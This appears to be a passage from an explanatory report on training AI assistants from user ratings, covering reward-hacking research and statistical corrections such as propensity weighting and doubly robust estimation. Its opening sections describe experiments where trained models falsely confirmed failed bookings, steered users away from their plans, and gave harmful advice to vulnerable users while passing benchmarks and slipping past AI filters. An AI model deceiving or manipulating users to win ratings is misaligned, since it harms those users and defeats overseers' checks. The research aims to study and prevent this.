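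The model did not cause the tool failure, but if it always reported failures, each one would lower its rating regardless of the rest of its response. But the error appears in the model's context, so training can teach it to respond differently when one occurs. Suppose users rate an honest report of the failure 3 and a false confirmation 8. The highest-rated policy is then to answer honestly when the tool works and lie when it fails. More reliable tools would make these lies rarer, but lying after an error would still be rated higher than honesty.

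The trained model learned three ways to avoid reporting the error. It told users that the booking had succeeded, asked for more information as if it had not tried yet, or raised doubts about the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The third method works by changing what the user wants, since someone who no longer wants the ticket has no reason to be disappointed.

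The researchers' instructions made it easy for the model to learn to hide errors. They told the model that users could not see errors and would not know about one unless the model mentioned it. They also told the simulated rater that the user "doesn't like errors". But the instructions forbade the model to give any ticket details that did not come from a successful tool call, so it broke an explicit rule when it invented a confirmation. It did this because invented confirmations had earned better ratings.

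The environment is a poor guide to how quickly a real assistant would learn this. The tool failed every time, so every conversation gave the model practice at handling errors. Each conversation also ended long before the user could have reached the hotel and found that they had no reservation. Feedback given after that point could penalise the false confirmation.

### Targeting a small group of users

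In the first experiments, all users rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, who had traits such as being gullible or depending too much on the chatbot, rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. The other users rewarded it for advising against theirs. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice.

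This happens because the model can see the user's description, so it can learn a different answer for each kind of user, which raises the average rating. If it had to give everyone the same answer, the preferences of the 98% would outweigh those of the 2%. The size of the vulnerable group mainly affects how many examples the model has to learn from.

The 2% figure should not be taken as a threshold for real products, because the simulation used only the top sixteenth of conversations (6.25%) as positive examples. If the ranking covered all users together, vulnerable users who gave very high ratings could supply almost a third of those examples. In a real log, their share might be closer to 2%.

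The model could pick out gullible users even when nothing in the text described them as gullible. In a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the only clue was a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another test, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. When a model can't reliably tell the groups apart, it can also harm users who would never reward manipulation.

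Ordinary safety tests can easily miss behaviour this selective. The researchers tested their models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. The benchmark questions did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, but it quite often planned to manipulate or deceive the user for that supposed benefit. It rarely gave a harmful motive without mentioning the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. A model's stated concern for the user is also no evidence that its advice is safe.

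### Why safety data and AI filters fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the therapy model's behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. General examples of good behaviour apparently did not outweigh the high ratings for harmful answers to particular users. The safety examples did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a company that relied on the benchmarks would have thought the model safer than before.

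The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving it a simple question about harm, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

The model learned harmful behaviour despite the filter for two reasons. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking and advice conversations, the filter missed subtle steering. The filter's instructions for the booking conversations explained that users could not see errors and gave hiding errors as an example of deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had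 succeeded, but it more often tried to talk users out of booking.

Suppose a false confirmation is rated 8, a discouraging remark about the weather 6 and an honest report of failure 3. If a filter catches only the false confirmation, the discouraging remark becomes the best-rated answer left. Filtering a training set this way selects for answers that raise ratings without being recognised as harmful. For the honest report to come out on top, the filter would have to catch both of the other answers, or the company would have to rate honest reports of failure differently.

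### From simulated users to real people

Simulated users are useful for testing a training method because researchers know exactly what those users reward. Williams and colleagues' experiments show that ordinary training can turn a safety-trained model into one that targets a minority of users, and that two plausible safeguards can fail. These results are enough to refute the claim that such training is always safe.

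Simulated users cannot show how common the problem would be. The researchers instructed the raters to reward harmful answers. In the overspending conversations, for instance, the rater's instructions described a vulnerable user as someone who wanted the chatbot to approve of their spending. A language model's prediction cannot establish whether real people with this problem would give such answers a thumbs-up, or for how long. Another language model judged most of the harm, and its judgments depended partly on whether it had read that the user was gullible.

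These are also early results from a small 2024 model. Newer models may be better at recognising vulnerable users, but filters that detect manipulation may have improved too.

Later experiments with people support an assumption Williams and colleagues had to make in their simulation, that people may reward an assistant that works against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises a study from the same year in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would normally choose the inferior option, this would raise the share to between 56% and 67%. But the researchers gave the advisers their objective directly, so the study does not show that training on ratings would produce it.

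*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* also cites a study by Akbulut and colleagues with 10,101 participants, which found that a model's tendency to attempt manipulation did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Counting manipulative messages, as the AI judges in Williams and colleagues' experiments mostly did, is therefore a poor way to measure the effect on people.

In a 2024 study that Williams and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues found that training with reinforcement learning from human feedback can lead models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Paid evaluators are probably harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge its answer. Together, these studies make it plausible that training on real users' ratings would teach a model to manipulate some users, but none tested the whole process from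 users' ratings to a manipulative model.

### Removing the incentive to influence mood

If filters cannot detect every form of manipulation, a company could try to stop rewarding models for influencing users. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose that developers first choose a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's mood, that is easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to define a good reward. Developers then score each answer as if it had not affected that part.

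Let Z(a) be the user's mood after answer a, and let ā be a default answer, such as a neutral reply. Ordinary training and the path-specific objective maximise different quantities:

ordinary: E[ R(a, Z(a)) ]
path-specific: E[ R(a, Z(ā)) ]

Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank reply gets 7 points for its content but loses 2 because it disappoints the user. A flattering reply gets 4 points for its content and gains 3 because it cheers the user up. The flattering reply wins 7 to 5 on the ordinary score. The frank reply wins 7 to 4 if both are scored as though the user were in the mood that a neutral reply would have produced.

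Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a small game. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. The long path earns 1 point and the short one 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. When the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the agent takes the long path, because it is scored as if pushing did not move the person. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, so it can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

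They also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, treating users' interests as the delicate part. Interests shifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but removing the incentive to influence them did not stop the shift entirely. Interests shifted even when recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

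A path-specific objective would still allow a model to comfort a distressed user, which is legitimate and often the main purpose of the conversation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention so that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if that outcome helps it achieve its goal. By this definition, the model could comfort someone as a side effect of giving a good answer, but it would not do so in order to get a better rating.

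For a user in distress, that may not be enough. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be bad. A distressed person's mood is not stable, since a model that isn't rewarded for considering it could easily make it worse with a correct but blunt reply. A company would need to reward kindness separately, for example by having trained assessors judge whether a reply suits the situation, so that the model's reward for comforting people did not depend on their ratings.

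The mathematics also doesn't determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's example can be retold with the same numbers so that the influence seems desirable. Someone who dislikes physiotherapy at first but is later glad of it would fit the same pattern. Developers have to decide which channels of influence to block, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

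The practical obstacles are at least as serious. To calculate the score, a company needs a measure of the user's mood and a causal model of how answers affect mood and how mood affects ratings. Experiments can in principle be enough to estimate the effect over a single step, but not over several turns, because progress on the task then affects later ratings both directly, which should count, and through the user's mood, which should not. Separating these two effects requires further assumptions. They are easier to satisfy in a simulation, but the quality of the score then depends on how well the simulated user represents real users.

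Farquhar and colleagues suggest simpler approximations, such as holding the delicate state at its starting value. For a user who starts out furious, this would mean scoring every reply as if the user stayed furious. That would remove the reward for flattery, but also for calming the user by fixing the problem.

The method looks more practical for beliefs about whether a task succeeded, because the company often knows the truth. In the booking environment, the default could be an honest report of the error. Each reply would then get the rating a user who knew about the failure would give. That user would be very unlikely to reward a false confirmation, and would probably find a remark about the weather evasive. The company would still have to predict the rating, but it could learn of the failure from the tool's log instead of guessing what the user believed.

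## Statistical corrections and how well they have worked

Pollsters who reach too few young people often give each young respondent's answers more weight. An AI company can similarly give more weight to ratings that were less likely to appear in its log, if it knows each rating's propensity, meaning the probability that the rating would appear there. The calculation is simple, but the log rarely contains enough information to work out the propensities.

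### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose a company wants to know the average rating of N answers, but users have rated only some of them. Let Yᵢ be the rating that the user would give answer i, and pᵢ the probability that the user actually gives it. Oᵢ is 1 if the rating appears in the log and 0 if it doesn't. Inverse propensity weighting estimates the average as

(1/N) Σᵢ Oᵢ Yᵢ / pᵢ

Since Oᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ, the expected value of each term is pᵢ · Yᵢ / pᵢ = Yᵢ, so the estimate is right on average. A rating that had a 1% chance of appearing counts for 100 answers.

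For example, say 800 of 1,000 answers are good. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the company gets 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 29%. If it knows the two response rates, it can divide each count by its rate to get 800 satisfied users and 200 dissatisfied ones, which recovers the true figure of 80%.

Weighting can also correct for which answers the assistant gave. In the earlier example of busy servers, short answers satisfied 64% of users and long ones 71%, but only because the assistant gave most of its short answers at peak times. The chance of a short answer was 20% off-peak and 80% at peak times. Dividing by these chances, and by the matching ones for long answers, gives

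short: (200 × 0.80 / 0.2 + 800 × 0.60 / 0.8) / 2,000 = 70%
long: (800 × 0.75 / 0.8 + 200 × 0.55 / 0.2) / 2,000 = 65%

The method requires correct propensities (the probability of each answer being chosen), all of them above zero, and a record of everything that affects both which answer is chosen and how it is rated.

The correction also makes the estimate noisier. In the thumbs example, each extra thumbs-up adds 100 satisfied users to the estimate. The number of thumbs-up would typically vary by about 3 by chance, so the estimate of 800 satisfied users has a standard error of about 280. With 11 thumbs-up instead of 8, the estimate would be 1,100 satisfied users, which is impossible because the company gave only 1,000 answers.

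A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Eleven thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down then give 1,100 / (1,100 + 200) = 85%, and the standard error falls from 28 percentage points to about 7. This introduces a small bias that shrinks as more ratings come in, but more ratings do not correct the error caused by wrong propensities. If the company wrongly believed that 2% of satisfied users respond, it would estimate 67% however many ratings it collected.

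### Doubly robust estimation

A company can also train a model to predict the missing ratings. The doubly robust estimator starts from these predictions and uses weighting to correct their errors:

(1/N) Σᵢ [ ĝᵢ + Oᵢ (Yᵢ − ĝᵢ) / p̂ᵢ ]

Here ĝᵢ is the predicted rating and p̂ᵢ the estimated propensity. The expected value of each term is ĝᵢ + (pᵢ / p̂ᵢ)(Yᵢ − ĝᵢ). Subtracting the true rating Yᵢ leaves the bias:

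(pᵢ / p̂ᵢ − 1)(Yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

The bias is zero if either the propensity or the prediction is right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. The estimate is also usually less noisy, because the large weights multiply only the prediction errors instead of whole ratings.

If the model's predictions and the estimated propensities are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be more or less accurate than the prediction alone, depending on the errors. Suppose true satisfaction is 80%, the model predicts 60%, and the estimated propensities are twice the true ones. Weighting alone would give 40%, while the doubly robust estimate would be 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 70%. But if the estimated propensities are a third of the true ones, the doubly robust estimate would be 60 + 3 × 20 = 120%, which is worse than the prediction alone.

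The two parts can also be wrong for the same reason. If a company in the thumbs example knew nothing about its users except their clicks, it would estimate a response rate of 2.8% for everyone and predict 29% approval. The doubly robust estimate would also be 29%. Neither part can correct the other, because both rely on the assumption that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond.

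### Tests on ratings and clicks

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) brought propensity weighting to recommender systems in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They used a model to fill in the missing ratings in a public set of film ratings and treated the completed set as the truth. They then revealed 5% of it, mostly high ratings, and tried to judge several prediction systems from the revealed part. The table shows the average error in stars for two of these systems.

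| System's mistake | True error | Estimate from raw ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts five stars for some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicts five stars for some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The raw ratings made the worse system look much better because few people rate films they hate, so its mistakes rarely appeared. Weighting the ratings gave the right answer, but the researchers had set the propensities themselves.

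They also tested the method on two sets of real ratings, where they had to estimate the propensities. One was the LaunchCast radio data that Marlin and colleagues collected, which includes ratings of randomly chosen songs. Weighting reduced the mean squared error on those songs from 1.89 to 0.99. To estimate the propensities, the researchers used Bayes' theorem:

P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) · P(rated) / P(r stars)

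The ordinary log contains the data for both terms in the numerator, but not for the denominator, which is the share of all songs, rated or not, that listeners would give r stars. The researchers estimated that share from about 2,700 of the random ratings, which they left out of the test.

For the second set, they asked 290 people to look for a coat in a simulated online shop, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. They estimated the propensities without any random ratings, from details such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour. The error fell by 9%, from 1.20 to 1.09, compared with 48% for the songs. The use of random ratings for the songs may explain part of this difference. Stronger selection may also explain part of it, since LaunchCast listeners rated very few of the songs they disliked.

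Rough estimates of propensities can still be useful. In the film simulation, Schnabel and colleagues estimated them from smaller and smaller random samples, and weighting never did worse than using the raw ratings. They also showed that overestimating very small propensities can help, because the reduction in noise may outweigh the added bias.

An AI company could use Bayes' theorem in the same way, but in the thumbs example it would first need to know that 80% of users are satisfied. If it learned this from a random sample, it would no longer need the correction to estimate overall quality. But it could still apply the response rates to the rest of its log, which is much larger than the sample, and train on that.

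For clicks on search results, the propensity is the chance that the user looked at the result. If people look at the fifth result a fifth as often as the first, a click on it should count five times as much. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) developed a way to train search engines on clicks weighted like this. Their method doesn't need repeated queries, which matters because many queries are rare. They report that it was robust to noisy clicks and somewhat wrong propensities, and substantially improved the results of a working search engine.

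The position of a search result is relatively easy to correct for, because the search engine records it and the company can vary it at random to measure its effect. A user's mood is harder to correct for. Nobody records it, and a company cannot ethically make people angry to measure the effect on their ratings.

### Weighting whole texts

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, applied both estimators to training language models. Their data consist of single texts with a numerical response from a reader, which resembles deployment feedback more closely than paired comparisons do. But a random process decided who read what, so the readers' own preferences could not influence which texts they saw. The value of a new model f is then

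V(f) = E[ (P_f(X) / P_R(X)) · Y ]

where X is a text from the data, Y is the reader's response, P_R(X) is the probability of that text in the data, and P_f(X) is the probability that the new model would write it. Training adjusts the model to raise this value.

Noise is a serious problem for this estimate because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. If a new model makes each of 200 words 2% more likely, the text's weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it makes each word 2% less likely, the weight is about 0.018. A few texts can therefore dominate the estimate even when the two models are very similar.

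The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, to write social media comments that readers would not consider hateful. In a separate task, they trained it to write texts about the Hong Kong protests of 2019–2020 that would increase readers' support for US help to Hong Kong. They compared plain weighting and the doubly robust method with training only on predicted responses, which is similar to how companies train on a reward model.

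GPT-4 chose between the models' texts. The doubly robust method beat the prediction-only model on the hate speech task, and plain weighting beat it on the Hong Kong task, where readers' responses were hard to predict. GPT-4 is a noisy judge of such texts. Its agreement with human readers (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.22, although the readers agreed with each other even less (0.17).

To test robustness, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every response in the data used to train the prediction model, so that it learned to favour the worst texts. This significantly harmed the prediction-only model but not the doubly robust one, which could recover because its weighting part still used the correct, randomised data. The experiment supports combining a large biased log with a smaller randomised set, but it doesn't show that a correction can work without the randomised data. Reversing every response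 is also a much simpler distortion than a hidden cause that affects some users and answers.

The mathematical guarantee is somewhat weaker in practice than in theory because it requires the exact probabilities P_R, and the researchers used a language model's estimates instead. The random assignment supplies the exact probabilities, but the estimates worked better.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to paired comparisons. Its method converges on the right result if either the model of people's preferences or the model of how the answers were generated is correct.

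The Hong Kong task also shows a limit of causal corrections. It aimed to find texts that change readers' opinions, so a perfect correction would find the most persuasive texts, whether or not they were fair. Similarly, if flattery causes users to click thumbs-up, an unbiased estimate of a response's effect on ratings will favour flattery.

### What thumbs counts leave open

In the thumbs example, the company recovered the true figure because it knew how often each kind of user responds. Without that knowledge, the 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down are consistent with very different levels of quality. If dissatisfied users are κ times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the share of good answers is

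q = 8κ / (8κ + 20)

| κ | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 1.6% | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 6% | 67% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 18% | 89% |

Every row predicts exactly the same counts from 1,000 answers, so a larger log could not show which row is right. It would only narrow the margin of error around each one.

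Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to resolve this with prior knowledge of how people use feedback buttons. Their method sorts conversations into topics and estimates the quality and the two response rates for each one. Because each topic supplies only two useful numbers for these three unknowns, its thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, the method also uses priors, which are assumptions about the likely values set before looking at the data. The priors put the response rate of satisfied users at around 7% and κ at around 2.5, both with a wide margin, and make no strong assumption about quality.

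The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. They counted answers that scored at least 7 out of 10 as good, which made the true quality 62.5%. They then simulated the clicks, letting κ differ between topics up to a maximum that they varied. The table shows the error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Maximum κ | Raw approval rate | Weighted by topic | Weak priors | Informed priors |
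|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

(The paper's abstract gives the raw error as 25 to 43 points, but its results start at 2.5.)

Weighting by topic corrects for some topics getting more feedback than others, but not for dissatisfied users responding more often within a topic, so its error grew with κ. More elaborate models did not solve this either. At the highest κ tested, 10, all four models without informed priors were off by 22 to 33 points. The informed model was off by 4 to 13 points across the whole range of κ. When satisfaction had no effect on who responded, it did worse than the raw approval rate because its prior led it to correct for a bias that wasn't there.

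The informed model succeeded largely because its priors matched the simulation well. The simulated response rate of satisfied users averaged 7%, exactly the centre of the prior. At a maximum κ of 10, about 4.4% of all answers received a thumbs-up. Dividing that by 7% gives 62%, which is closer to the truth than the model's own estimate of 55%. The experiment shows that accurate knowledge of response rates solves the problem, but it does not show that companies have this knowledge.

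For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the company's own counts, on the assumption that about half of all answers are good. The centre for κ is then the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. In the thumbs example this is 20 / 8 = 2.5, which the table above matches with a quality of 50%. This is not a coincidence. With U thumbs-up and D thumbs-down, setting κ to D/U always gives

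q = U(D/U) / (U(D/U) + D) = 1/2

so the centre of these priors implies 50% quality whatever the counts are. The researchers argue that the margins are wide enough to allow for any plausible quality between 30% and 70%. In the thumbs example, though, the true κ of 10 lies outside the prior's 95% range of about 0.8 to 8.

The model's 95% interval contained the true quality in all 50 repeated simulations, but it was typically 40 points wide, too wide for a company to determine whether an update improved its AI model by 5 points. Users in the simulation also gave feedback on 16.7% of answers, far more than in the chat and coding products for which companies have published rates. The method discarded almost half of the answers because their prompts did not fit any clear topic. In a real product, those answers might differ in quality from the rest.

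A company can't choose between such corrections by checking which one best predicts its feedback. In the main test, the informed model and a basic one predicted the feedback almost equally well, though the basic model's estimate of quality was wrong by 26 points. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend testing corrections on simulated data with a known answer, and comparing their results with people's judgments of a small set of conversations.

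If the company only wants to know whether a new version is better, it may not need κ, because response rates that depend only on satisfaction do not change which version ranks higher. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down changes between versions by the same factor as the true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users. This works as long as the new version does not change who responds, for example by asking for ratings.

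### Learning from copies

Implicit feedback often has no negative signal. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have liked it too. Han and colleagues labelled every answer without a heart 0, which treats the two cases alike. In Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, the researchers propose a method called ImplicitRM that tries to separate them. It assumes that a copy requires both a satisfied user and a user inclined to act:

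P(copy | x) = q(x) · t(x)

Here x is the prompt and answer, q(x) is the probability that the user is satisfied, and t(x) is the probability that the user is inclined to copy. One network estimates q and another estimates t. If q is 0.8 and t is 0.1, the probability that the user will not copy the answer is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 92%, and the probability that an uncopied answer satisfied the user is 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.92 = 78%. ImplicitRM trains on this second probability instead of the label 0, then updates both networks and repeats the calculation.

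The researchers simulated copying on three public datasets with known labels. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of those labels and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Uncopied counts as bad | Plain propensity weighting | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
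| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting helped little because it still counted uncopied answers as bad. Methods designed for data without negative labels did much better, and ImplicitRM improved on the best of them by 0.03 to 0.05. Its advantage over the simplest approach was largest when few satisfied users copied the answer. On UltraFeedback, its R² was higher by about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users copied and by 0.10 when 90% did.

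Hao Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but there is no way to confirm this from the log. If users copy 8% of a certain kind of answer, it could be that 80% are satisfied and 10% of those copy, or that 10% are satisfied and 80% of those copy. The objective also treats the two networks identically, so swapping their outputs would fit the log equally well, and the copies alone don't show which network has learned satisfaction.

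The simulation may have made this easier than it would be in practice, because the chance that a simulated user acted depended on the answer's true label, so both networks could learn something about quality. Real users also copy code more often than conversation, however good the conversation is.

A reward model trained with ImplicitRM also made chat models safer. A version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests, compared with 0.84 for a version whose reward model treated uncopied answers as bad. But in this experiment, simulated users copied only answers that annotators had labelled safe. Liu and colleagues found that real users often praise a model for answering inappropriate requests, so training on real copies might make models less safe.

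Another recent method, *CausalRM*, is designed for observational user feedback that also contains mistakes. It weights each answer by its chance of getting feedback and adjusts the training loss for errors in the labels. For example, if users click the wrong button 10% of the time, a true approval rate of 80% appears as 74%, and a company that knows the error rate can reverse the calculation. The paper reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, both safety benchmarks. Both adjustments require information about how users respond, either from outside the log or from assumptions.

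### When users want different things

Knowing more about users can help, but only if the data cover enough combinations of users and prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran experiments that linked raters' objectives to the kind of prompt, as happens when medical experts ask most of the technical questions.

One study compared an ordinary reward model with two alternatives. A multihead model processes every text in the same way but has a separate output for each objective. An adversarial model adds a second network that is trained to predict the rater's objective from the processed text, and training penalises the reward model when the prediction is correct. This is meant to stop the reward model from using the kind of prompt as a clue to what the rater wants.

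Such designs can make a reward model more robust, but they cannot make up for missing data. If experts never ask simple questions, the log contains no evidence of which answers they would prefer for such questions.

The researchers also told the models each rater's objective. A company usually has to guess a user's objective from the conversation, and its guesses may be least reliable for people whose requests are unusual for their group, such as a patient who pastes in a specialist's letter.

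### Reward models that ignore features of the answer

Many recent methods with "causal" in their name try to stop a reward model from giving higher scores for features, such as length or flattery, that accompany good answers without making them good. This is a different problem from user feedback that reflects more than the model's answer.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a condition called counterfactual invariance. If T(z) is the version of a prompt and answer that would exist if some irrelevant feature had the value z, the reward r should satisfy

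r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

For length, this means a 50-word and a 100-word version of the same answer should get the same score. Such pairs are hard to produce, so the method enforces a weaker condition. It sorts answers into groups by length and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the distribution of scores differs between groups. An "unconditional" version compares all answers together, while a "conditional" version makes the comparison separately for preferred and rejected answers.

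In one test, researchers added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. A chat model trained with an ordinary reward model then used the sentence in all 50 of its sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. That share fell to 63% with the unconditional version of the correction and 20% with the conditional version. This measure may exaggerate the improvement, since a prompt with 49 such answers out of 50 no longer counts. In every prompt, the user had suggested the correct answer, so the sentence was true. The test therefore shows that the method can make a model use a learned phrase less often, but not that it stops a model from agreeing with users who are wrong.

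The penalty can also remove useful information. Tests on film reviews used training data that linked certain topics to positive opinions. The conditional version reduced the bias but classified about 59% of reviews correctly, compared with 74% for the ordinary model and 88% for the unconditional version. On restaurant reviews, both versions were more than 94% accurate. A developer would therefore have to test which version suits a product, and would also have to name the unwanted feature in advance.

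Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to correct the reward without naming the feature to correct for. Their model splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training removes from that part the information that makes those predictions accurate. The model must also be able to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so it can't just discard that information.

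On unfamiliar data, this reward model chose the preferred answer 85.6% of the time in mathematics and 62.3% in dialogue, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for an ordinary reward model. The researchers also planted a phrase in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, as in the previous test. On similar test data with the phrase added at random, the new model's accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points and the ordinary model's by 11.4.

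It isn't clear why the method resists the planted phrase. The phrase helped predict preferences during training, so a rule that gathers all predictive information in one part should have put the phrase there. A separate limit on how much information that part can hold may have kept it out. With user ratings, flattery could be harder to exclude than a fixed phrase, because it takes many forms and users do reward it.

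Written reasons could help a model learn which features matter. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on preferences with stated reasons. These models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those trained with other methods when conditions changed. The preferences were about the behaviour of artificial agents rather than chat, but users' comments might serve the same purpose.

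Correcting for an outside cause can preserve a real difference between answers that would be lost by removing a feature of the answer. In the busy-server example, a reward model that ignored length would not mistakenly favour long answers, but it would score short and long answers equally and miss the 5-point advantage that short answers really had. Weighting by time of day corrects the mistake and keeps the advantage because it uses the recorded cause of the problem.

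Yang and colleagues leave to future work the outside influences that change during a conversation, such as a user's growing frustration, which affects both the later prompts and the later ratings. Waiting time and luck are even harder for these methods to correct for, because they often do not appear in the text, as with Ben's slow server and expired password.

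## Changing how feedback is collected

Statistical corrections work poorly when nobody knows what else influenced a rating. A company can avoid part of this problem by varying what users see, showing them two answers at once, or asking for their opinion later. Each change has a drawback, usually that it takes more of users' time or gives some of them worse answers.

### Varying answers at random

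If the assistant with the busy servers had chosen between short and long answers by coin toss, average ratings would have shown the effect of length even if no one had recorded the server load. The company would also have known each answer's exact propensity, which the weighting methods require.

Language models already vary their answers because they choose words partly at random, but this variation provides little evidence about things a model rarely does. If a model rarely asks clarifying questions, a company could make it ask one in response to a random 5% of ambiguous requests and compare how those conversations end with how the rest do. Ratings of the question alone would be misleading, since users tend to wait for the final answer before giving a thumbs-up.

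Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how they perform for users of its website, randomises on a large scale. In its Agent Mode, people ask AI agents to write code, do research or create documents, and chance decides which model runs each session. In one week, users gave these agents 160,480 tasks. Random assignment allows Arena to estimate the effect of model m as

effect of m = E[ Y | m ] − (1/M) Σₖ E[ Y | k ]

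where Y is an outcome, such as whether the user approved of the result, and M is the number of models. Arena does not reveal the model even after the user has given feedback, so its name can't influence the rating. But random assignment does not make approval a good goal. OpenAI's A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o were random too.

Exploration also gives some people worse answers. Suppose one version satisfies 70% of users and another 65%, and a random 1% of users leave a rating. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the company needs about 1,400 ratings of each version, which takes about 140,000 conversations with each. About 7,000 more people will be dissatisfied than if everyone had received the better version. A 1-point difference takes about 25 times as many conversations to detect. Each conversation with the worse version is then a fifth as likely to add a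 dissatisfied user, so the test adds about five times as many in total. If 10% of users left ratings, both tests would add a tenth as many dissatisfied users.

A company can also randomise delays. If a rating is the sum of the answer's contribution f(x, a), the effect h(d) of a delay d, and the effect m of the user's mood, then random delays give

E[ R | d = 9 ] − E[ R | d = 2 ] = h(9) − h(2)

because answers and moods are the same on average in both groups. The company could then subtract the estimated h(d) from other ratings. But m would remain in every one of them. If angry users still received more apologies, apologies would still appear to cause bad ratings.

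Such a test makes some people wait, and it can only measure delays longer than the system's usual ones. The effect may also differ between users, as the laboratory experiments showed, so one average correction could make some ratings worse.

### What cancels in a comparison

Showing the same user two answers removes the effect of mood without anyone having to measure it. Write the user's reaction to answer a as

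R(a) = f(x, a) + u + p(a) + h(d_a) + k(a)

Here u is everything about the user and the moment that affects both answers equally, p(a) is the effect of the answer's position on the screen, and h(d_a) is the effect of its delay. The last term, k(a), is the user's particular reaction to this answer in this mood. Subtracting the same expression for answer b gives

R(a) − R(b) = [f(x, a) − f(x, b)] + [p(a) − p(b)] + [h(d_a) − h(d_b)] + [k(a) − k(b)]

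The shared part u cancels, however large it is. This holds even if angry users see more apologies, because each apology is compared with another answer to the same angry user.

Comparisons can also be much more precise. If the variance of u between ratings is four times that of everything else combined, comparing answers within one person needs a fifth as many pairs as comparing them between people.

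The k terms do not cancel. An apology that seems polite to a calm user may seem insincere to a furious one. The furious user's choice is good evidence of what furious users want, but a reward model may wrongly apply it to everyone, as with the medical experts' choices in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example.

### Position and speed

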